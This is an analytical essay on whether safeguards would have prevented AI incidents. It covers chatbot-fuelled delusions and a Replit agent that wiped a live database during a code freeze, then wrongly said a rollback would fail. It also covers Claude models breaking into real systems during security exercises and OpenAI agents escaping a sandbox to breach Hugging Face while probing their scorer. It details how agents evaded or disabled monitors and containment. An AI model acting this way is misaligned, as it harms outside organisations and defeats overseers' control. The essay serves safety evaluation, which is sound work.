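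A human reviewer could respond to the flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Brooks, a more reliable source than any classifier, reported his own case and offered OpenAI full transcripts, but several emails later he had no sign that anyone able to act had read them. Without more reviewers, another thousand flags a day would have lengthened the queue.

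Starting a new chat requires fewer resources and might plausibly help. OpenAI says that its safeguards become less effective in long conversations, and Gemini helped Brooks after weeks in which ChatGPT had only reassured him. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Gemini and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, encouraged delusions when researchers at City University of New York and King's College London posed as a user with symptoms of psychosis. Gemini may therefore have helped Brooks more because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him than because it was a safer product. His is only one case, though, and the researchers may have tested a different version of Gemini. A new ChatGPT conversation may not be a completely fresh start either, because ChatGPT can carry over stored memories of the user. OpenAI has seen some cases in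 which those memories worsened the effects of sycophancy.

OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement gives no figure for their effect. Stanford researchers who studied the conversations of people harmed by delusional spirals found that chatbots lack ways to slow the spiral or direct the person to help, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Some of the people in their data lost their careers, and one died by suicide.

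Good evidence on any of these responses would have to track users over time, not just analyse their messages. A company could introduce a response gradually, in random order, among users whose conversations trigger a flag. Over the following weeks, it could compare users who have the response with those still waiting for it on how long they talk at night, whether the belief keeps coming up and how they say they are doing. Nobody has proved that these protections work, so the trial would not wrongly withhold a proven protection from people in distress, and any staged rollout delays a feature for some users anyway. Alongside the study that produced the classifiers, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a controlled trial of how chatbot use affects people, so trials of this general kind are feasible.

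The flags also need to be checked against what happened to the users. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* describes a project at the University of California, San Francisco, that combines chat logs with clinical data. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, hopes to learn whether anything in the logs predicts a mental health crisis. If nothing does, a classifier could label every message correctly and still flag people who aren't heading for a crisis.

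### Safer replies

Changing the model's replies is the intervention with the most supporting data. OpenAI can train the model to answer more carefully, which protects every user of that model without needing a flag. It can also use a flag to send a sensitive conversation to a safer model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers or rating replies. OpenAI measured the change in three ways: it ran automated graders on sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, estimated the rate of bad replies in live use, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies. The table shows the fall in undesired replies on each measure. The automated figures are calculated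 from OpenAI's scores before and after the update. In the first row, for example, the share of replies that met the standard rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

| Type of conversation | Automated test, against earlier GPT-5 | Live use, against earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
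| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every row, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI regards as more sycophantic than GPT-5. This may be partly because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to measure it, so the automated score partly reflects how well the model learned those guides. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If it chose some because the earlier model had failed on them, that selection lowered the earlier model's score, and almost any successor would have looked better.

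The clinicians' figures may instead understate the improvement, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, they would agree about 75% of the time, and a true fall in bad replies from 40% to 15% would be measured as a fall from 43% to 25.5%. The measured reduction would be 41% instead of the true 62.5%. Disagreement among the clinicians could therefore account for much of the gap between their figures and those from live use. This correction doesn't apply if they disagreed because they hold different views of good care, rather than because they made mistakes.

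The simulation by the New York and London researchers offers some outside support. A newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude slowed the conversation down, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. But the user was an invented persona, so the study tested only the chatbots' replies and could not show whether a real person would have recovered.

A 65% fall in bad replies could prevent much more or much less than 65% of the harm. Brooks asked for confirmation more than fifty times. If each answer had independently had a one-in-ten chance of being honest, the chance of at least one honest answer in fifty would have been 99.5%, and one clear "no" might have been enough. But the answers within a conversation are not independent, because the model bases each reply on what it has already written, so earlier reassurances make another more likely. One honest reply among forty-nine flattering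 ones might also have made little impression. OpenAI tested the October model on difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide and estimated that it stayed more than 95% reliable, but it gives no matching figure for long conversations about delusions, like Brooks's.

### False alarms

Most ChatGPT users are not in a crisis, and that makes it hard to find the few who are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a group of 1,000,000 users, that is 700 people. Suppose, with invented rates, that a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

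correct flags = 0.90 × 700 = 630

false flags = 0.01 × 999,300 = 9,993

Only about 6% of the hypothetical classifier's flags are correct, although it seems accurate by most standards. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites OpenAI's percentage alongside the 800 million weekly users its chief executive had recently claimed. With that many users, the classifier would flag about 8.5 million people a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers.

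The 0.07% figure is uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. If it reached 0.07% by counting the users its tools had flagged, those tools have a false positive rate far below the hypothetical 1%. But some of the 700 would then be false positives, and the count would leave out anyone the tools missed.

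A classifier that judges single messages does even worse. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million. With the same invented rates, the classifier would flag 90 of those and 9,999 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Acting on any single flag would also affect most ordinary users, because someone who sends 100 ordinary messages, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one.

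Combining many messages from the same person can make most alarms correct. Suppose the classifier checks each user twice, on separate stretches of conversation, and raises an alarm only if both checks flag the user. If the errors are independent, it catches 81% of the 700, or 567 people, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, about 100 people. Then 85% of the alarms are correct, but the two checks miss 63 more people who needed help than a single check would.

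Independence is a generous assumption, because some users will trigger false flags every time. These might include a novelist who spends months on a character who believes he cannot die, or a mathematician who really has found something new. If one user in every thousand is like this, they add about 1,000 false alarms that a second check won't remove. The share of alarms that are correct then drops from 85% to about a third. Even with a classifier that made no other mistakes, the share would be only about 41%.

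The classifier needs a different kind of information to do better. It could compare people with their own past behaviour, which would help with the novelist, whose conversations have always looked that way, and might pick out someone like Brooks, whose conversations changed. The number and timing of messages may also help. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit that describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, an average of one every two minutes, day and night. A company could notice such a pattern without reading the conversation, which would partly meet the privacy objection to scanning people's chats that Stanford HAI notes.

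The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each flag. When 6% of flags are right, about 16 other people get the same response for every person in difficulty. A more careful reply or a suggestion to take a break would do those 16 people very little harm. Having a stranger read their private conversations, or losing access to their accounts, would harm them much more. A company could therefore respond to a first flag with a safer model and keep human review for people whose conversations continue in the same way. Reviewers would then have far fewer cases to read, and they could also see how each person had responded to the safer replies.

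## Coding agents: testing safeguards on recorded failures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. On the ninth day the agent nonetheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it worked when he tried it.

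Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. Replit began giving applications separate databases for development and live use. It also made the agent search Replit's documentation, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code but not change it. Masad also pointed out that users could already restore a whole project with one click.

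Planning mode would have taken effect earliest in this sequence. It enforces a freeze by removing the agent's ability to act, whereas the agent may disregard an instruction. It protects only users who switch it on, but Lemkin probably would have done so, since he was asking for a freeze.

Separate databases would have protected the live data regardless of why the agent ran the command. The replication by Wang and colleagues supports this, since no model wiped the live data when the software tests used a temporary database. Some risk remains, because somebody eventually has to apply changes to the live database, and an agent with permission to do that can still destroy it. The documentation search and the restore button help only after a deletion. A correct answer about the rollback would have spared Lemkin some distress but would not have prevented the deletion.

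### The records an investigator needs

The agent's explanation of "panic" is poor evidence about the cause, because the agent wrote it after the event and was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that links each possible cause to the records that could confirm it.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses. They include its training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a task, and include how the user defined it, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act. Ezell and colleagues use the term to classify behaviour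 and do not assume that agents think as people do. In their scheme, system and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which immediately precede the incident.

Applied to the Replit deletion, the framework gives something like this:

| Category | Possible cause | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding let the agent run destructive commands without approval | System prompt, scaffolding logs, history of changes to the product |
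| Contextual factor | The agent's tools reached the live database, and the freeze existed only as text | User's messages, tool permissions, state of the database before and after |
| Cognitive error (understanding) | The agent treated empty results as a fault to repair | Query results, the model's written reasoning |
| Cognitive error (decision) | The agent put the repair ahead of the freeze | The model's written reasoning, full sequence of actions |

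Public accounts support the contextual explanation fairly well, since Replit's main fix was to separate the databases. Lemkin could supply his own messages, but only Replit would have the scaffolding logs. Those records may not last long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law requires it. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation begins. To re-run the incident, an investigator would also need the exact model version, its settings and access to the scaffolding.

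The framework produces hypotheses but does not estimate how likely they are or how much each fix would help. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data through hidden text in an email. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

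### Fifty-two overeager actions

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time some stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode, some low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go through automatically, and a classifier decides on the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful. A quick check errs towards blocking, then a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

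Anthropic tested the system on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. Its log of past misbehaviour includes an attempt to alter a production database, which closely resembles the Replit case.

| | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
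| Both checks | 17% | 0.4% |

A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 actions. (No whole number of actions gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 9% to 30%. That is enough to show that the classifier stops most actions of this kind, but the sample is too small to distinguish a 17% miss rate from a 12% one, or to give the separate rate for each cause that an intervention model needs. For example, if ten of the 52 were deletions and the classifier caught them all, its true miss rate for deletions could still be around 25%. The false alarm rate is known much more precisely, at 0.3% to 0.5%.

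Anthropic took the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample omits any that nobody noticed. It also favours human reviewers in any comparison, because it includes actions that they had already stopped. Anthropic used the same 52 to tune the classifier and choose what information to give it, so the measured miss rate is probably lower than the rate on new cases.

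A stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gave a very different result. The testers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the missed actions were of a kind that is never sent to the classifier. Sending the classifier more kinds of action might stop those, but improving the classifier itself would not.

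Both miss rates can be right for their own samples, so a forecast for an incident depends on which sample it resembles. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Lemkin had expressly refused consent, so his case was clearer than most. For a single attempt at the deletion, a miss rate towards the lower end of the 9% to 30% range therefore seems more plausible than 81%.

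The benefit also depends on what auto mode replaces. For someone who had switched off every permission request, it would have stopped about 83% of actions like the 52 tested. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who reads each request carefully might be worse off with it. The company later made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Changing the default mainly raises coverage, because it reaches people who never open the settings.

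A false alarm does less harm here than in the chatbot case. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control goes back to the user.

### Three intrusions during security exercises

In September 2026 Anthropic tested its safeguards on records of more serious incidents. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products.

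Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on the records of three incidents, along with an offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts after the event:

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | 66% | Would probably have missed it (flagged about 1% of actions) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's | 55% | Would have flagged it (about 50% of actions during the attack) |
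| An internal research model broke into systems near its target | 7% | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so these shares can be used to estimate whether it would have stopped each attack. If every action independently had a 66% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would come after about seven actions on average, and at 55% after about 11. At 7%, the limit of twenty blocks would come first, after about 286 actions, but the research model's main run of break-ins took only about 256. Real blocks cluster, so these estimates are rough, but they agree with Anthropic's judgement that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks and might not have stopped the third.

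The offline monitor performed poorly on the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. In the research model's incident, however, the reasoning revealed the harm. A monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't would therefore catch only some of the same failures, which is an argument for running both.

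Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, but this is little evidence that they are a practical safeguard. The instructions openly described an offensive exercise, so the classifiers would have blocked legitimate exercises too, which is why Anthropic does not use them in such tests. Its newer blocking monitors also caught all three incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect this sort of behaviour, so their success is about as informative as that of Uber's repaired software in the simulated Tempe crash.

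### Changing one thing and running the agent again

A retrospective test ends when the safeguard raises an alarm or blocks an action, but replay can follow what happens next. Engineers restore an agent's environment to an earlier step, change one thing, such as an instruction or a permission, and let the agent continue. They repeat this many times with and without the change. Canale and Soulis used this method in their simulated shop.

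Runs without the change matter as much as runs with it. In the real incident, the internal research model eventually recognised a company's name, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the unchanged transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The recorded ending was probably lucky, and an investigator who used it as the baseline would have badly underestimated the benefit of any safeguard that made the model stop.

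Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did.

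Because every unmodified run went wrong, the reminder cannot have spoiled a run that would have gone well, so the average effect and the probability of necessity are both 90% for these replays. But this is the chance of stopping immediately, and the fall to 40% suggests that the effect of one reminder would not last long. A program that repeated the limits before each risky action would probably work better than an instruction given once, hours earlier.

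Replay can also help to choose between explanations. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model had already treated the company as real but had not checked whether it had permission. None of the original instructions stated which systems were in scope, and adding a sentence about that would take almost no effort.

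An approved way to give up was also easy to provide and effective. The research model's assigned target had shut down automatically, which made its task impossible. In replays where the model could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding the target gone. When it was offered the same option later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

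Results from replays do not always carry over to fresh runs. Anthropic put a newer model, Claude Opus 5, at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and Opus 5 declined the next step in every replay. But in similar simulated exercises run from the beginning, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These longer tests were biased too, because the program running them was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

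An investigator also has to choose which step to change. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such guesses by editing the suspected message or plan and running the system again. This turned between 18% and 28% of failed runs into successes on two sets of general tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could each repair the same run. Many failures therefore have no single faulty step, and low scores for finding the step are partly due to the false assumption that there is only one.

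### Rules written after an incident

Replit could also have written a rule against the command that deleted Lemkin's data. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested how well an agent can learn from its own incidents by writing such rules. After each action, their system has the agent compare its surroundings with short descriptions of known kinds of incident. If one matches, the agent limits the damage, undoes what it can and writes a rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. In later tasks, the system checks each new plan against the rules and blocks it if it matches one.

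Xiao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on GPT-5 the same 100 risky tasks three times. The agent had no rules in the first round, which produced 54 incidents. The second round produced 6 and the third none, by which time the agent had nine rules. Incidents involving a simulated household robot fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2.

The fall is too large to be chance, and nine rules that deal with 54 incidents must cover more than the exact actions that prompted them. But the agent was tested on the same tasks it had written the rules for. A better test of recurrence would be to write the rules using half of the tasks and count incidents on the other half. Xiao and colleagues also report no false alarm test for the coding agent, and an agent that blocked every plan would also have zero incidents. They found no false alarms in 50 harmless tasks with the robot, which is consistent with a true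 rate of up to about 6%. The checks made those tasks take 44% longer.

The main weakness for someone in Lemkin's position is that the system looks for an incident after the action has happened. It recognised all eight cases in which the coding agent deleted sensitive files, but such a deletion cannot be undone, so the rule protects only later users. The method also relies on a description of the kind of incident, written in advance. The system detected about 96% of the coding agent's incidents with handwritten descriptions and 85% with descriptions written by GPT-5.

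### Cutting off the internet

All the safeguards tested so far have to tell a bad action from a good one. Anthropic avoided that problem after a later set of incidents by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, although it judged their impact minimal, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data and evaded limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

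Anthropic already had a more targeted measure, described in its August *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier leaves other evaluations undisturbed, but it may do little about the October behaviours. For example, it might not flag an agent that submits the wrong form on a website it was allowed to visit, because that involves neither an escape attempt nor unexpected internet access.

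An evaluation with no internet connection cannot affect an outside website, whatever the model does and whether or not anyone detects it. Isolation would also have protected outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched internet access on, which is no longer its standard practice. Isolation guarantees this protection only if the connection is actually off. In the exercises behind the September assessment, Anthropic intended the environments to be isolated, but they were not. An isolation policy therefore needs its own coverage figure, based on network checks rather than the instructions given to the model.

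Cutting access affects every evaluation that needs the live web. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 1,000 of these evaluations and ten would affect an outside site. A classifier that catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly ends 1% of the others would prevent eight incidents and lose about ten good evaluations. Cutting access would prevent the other two incidents as well, but the company would have to move all 1,000 evaluations to a simulated web or cancel them. That seems excessive to prevent two mistaken form submissions, but much more worthwhile if one of the two incidents might be another malicious package that spreads to 15 organisations.

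A simulated web can also make the results less informative. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Such tests cannot easily show what the model would do on a site it believed was real. The suspension also does not cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, the other setting in the October report.

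## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face: what would have stopped it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct internet access, which Anthropic had not done in its misconfigured security exercises. The agents got around the block through an internal server that they installed software from.

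The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to attack a practice program and retrieve a secret code from it. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities.

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives the results of an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was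 already publicly available.

### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another on the software server and used it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed, but training and testing went on |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network, which set off an alarm | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
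| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server, after taking administrator control of it in June | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known flaw and restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–10 July | Found another way onto the internet, started a new message board and collected exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect the activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th |
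| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–21 July | Set off another alarm at OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests, recognised its own agents' role and announced it |

The message board began in May, when an agent that could not find a file it needed during a training run left a note on the server asking whether other agents had it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. The rebuild in July erased the board, but an agent stuck on an impossible task soon started a new one. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, according to OpenAI, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets,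 as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each code. Many searched Hugging Face for details of that program. OpenAI's version contained no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its code. Telling the agents this would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would also have ruined the test.

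The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a primary driver was trying to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most agents cared more about the scoring program. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 were labelled as mainly wanting to learn about the scoring, and about 30 as mainly wanting to find solutions or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, hiding the answers better would have removed the main motive for only a minority of the attackers.

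### OpenAI's claims about its safeguards

OpenAI's report claims that the guardrails in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It also claims that the monitoring it was using by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This monitoring uses AI to examine a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of misbehaviour. The evidence differs for each safeguard:

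| Safeguard | Claimed result | Records or test used | Running on the July tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work | Would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers | Model outputs from ExploitGym | No |
| The system prompt and scaffolding used in products | Can cut attacks on outside infrastructure to under 1% of the usual rate | A new evaluation, built after the incident | No |
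| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested | An unstated number of runs from the incident | No |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Unspecified records of activity related to the incident | No |

OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for any of the four.

The result for the classifiers is the least informative. Every good answer to ExploitGym is a cyberattack, so a classifier that flags those answers would also stop an agent doing what OpenAI had asked. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers had the same problem in the company's security exercises. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but did not test this.

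The figure for the system prompt comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall that far, which suggests a best case. OpenAI credits the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It does not name the model it tested. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use it. It must therefore have tested a different model, unless it built and ran the new evaluation within days of the incident.

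Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running so many agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 agents take the test and 5% of them would attack outside infrastructure. The better prompt would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. A single agent started the July message board, so ten could have started one too. They would probably have done much less damage than 700, but only if the prompt also kept other agents from joining them. OpenAI does not say whether agents in its new evaluation could read one another's messages, so the result may not apply to agents recruited that way, as most of the July attackers were.

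The auto-review result is stronger evidence because it comes from the incident itself. In OpenAI's products, auto-review either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. No user was present to confirm the ExploitGym agents' actions, so auto-review would have had to block them itself. It would also have needed to distinguish an attack on the practice program, which was the assignment, from an attack on the server next to it. OpenAI does not report how often auto-review would have blocked legitimate work on the test.

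OpenAI's claim about monitoring is the most specific. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alarm would have come more than a day earlier, before 04:38 on 10 July. How much earlier is unclear. Agents had been back on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, and an alarm then would have given OpenAI more than three days. By the morning of 9 July, the agents had taken over a testing application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. An alarm just before 04:38 on 10 July would fit OpenAI's claim but would have come too late to protect that organisation.

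Hindsight may also have helped the monitor. Before searching past runs for similar behaviour, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to catch more of what the investigation had found. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor behind the "more than a day" claim had the same adjustments. If so, the result has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

Detection still seems likely, because the agents rarely disguised their reasoning. One agent that refused to take part wrote that the others' work was "clearly infrastructure hacking". The number of agents also makes detection more likely. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of flagging each agent on the board, it would have a 39% chance of raising at least one alarm among the first 50 agents and would be practically certain to raise one among all 1,200. The true chances would be lower, because a monitor that misses one copy of a model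 tends to miss the others too.

False alarms also increase with the number of agents. If 20,000 well-behaved agents each had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, staff would receive about 200 false alarms. Checking them at half an hour each would take about 100 hours. Without the real false alarm rate, we can't tell whether OpenAI could run this monitor on large tests and still take its alarms seriously.

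Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI reported in early October that such agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Testing a monitor on old transcripts assumes that it stays on, but the July agents were skilled at interfering with the systems around them.

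### What happened after an alarm

Coverage, the first factor in the basic formula, was zero for all four safeguards in July. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It had left out the product guardrails on purpose, because a classifier that blocks hacking would have kept the tests from measuring the model's full hacking ability.

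Assuming full coverage instead is more realistic for some safeguards than for others. Switching on the classifiers would have prevented the break-in mainly by preventing the test itself. A monitor that only reads the transcript doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so OpenAI could have used one without spoiling the result. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation.

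The June alarm shows how prevention can fail after detection. A monitoring tool was running and detected the agents' scan of the network, so coverage and detection were both 1. The responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But they advised that the test could continue, which reduced the chance of prevention to zero.

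OpenAI's claim about monitoring only covers events up to the security team getting the alert. As with the flags in Brooks's case, most of the uncertainty is about the response to the alert, and OpenAI's record before the break-in is not encouraging. Staff had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but none led to a lasting stop.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have helped in June if someone had classed the alert as severe. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the test even if they thought it was harmless. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

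A pause in June might not have been enough, though. OpenAI did interrupt its cybersecurity tests after the alarm on 5 July. It took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they had used and started a clean copy. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. This is unusually direct evidence about a fix made for a past incident, because the same kind of agent got around it within about a day. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to use the pause to ask why its agents kept trying to get out. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

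Acting in late May could have achieved more. The research model trained while agents could reach the message board and the internet through the server. If OpenAI had closed both at once, the model would have had fewer chances to learn that behaviour and might have been less likely to repeat it in the July tests. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect.

### Isolation, training or management

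People who have studied the break-in disagree about its main cause, and each proposed cause suggests a different intervention.

To a security engineer, the obvious fault is the server, which was online and accepted requests from agents that were supposed to be offline. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out only by going through the server. A server that held copies of the necessary software but had no internet connection would have closed this route, regardless of what the agents intended or whether anyone was watching, but it would not have stopped them from leaving messages for one another.

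OpenAI has removed the server from its research sandboxes and is putting separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider computer cluster. If agents had a 10% chance of defeating each layer, and the layers were independent, they would have a 1% chance of defeating both. If one shared machine provided a way round both layers, the chance would be 10% again. Some research needs live web access, which OpenAI still plans to allow case by case through a controlled service.

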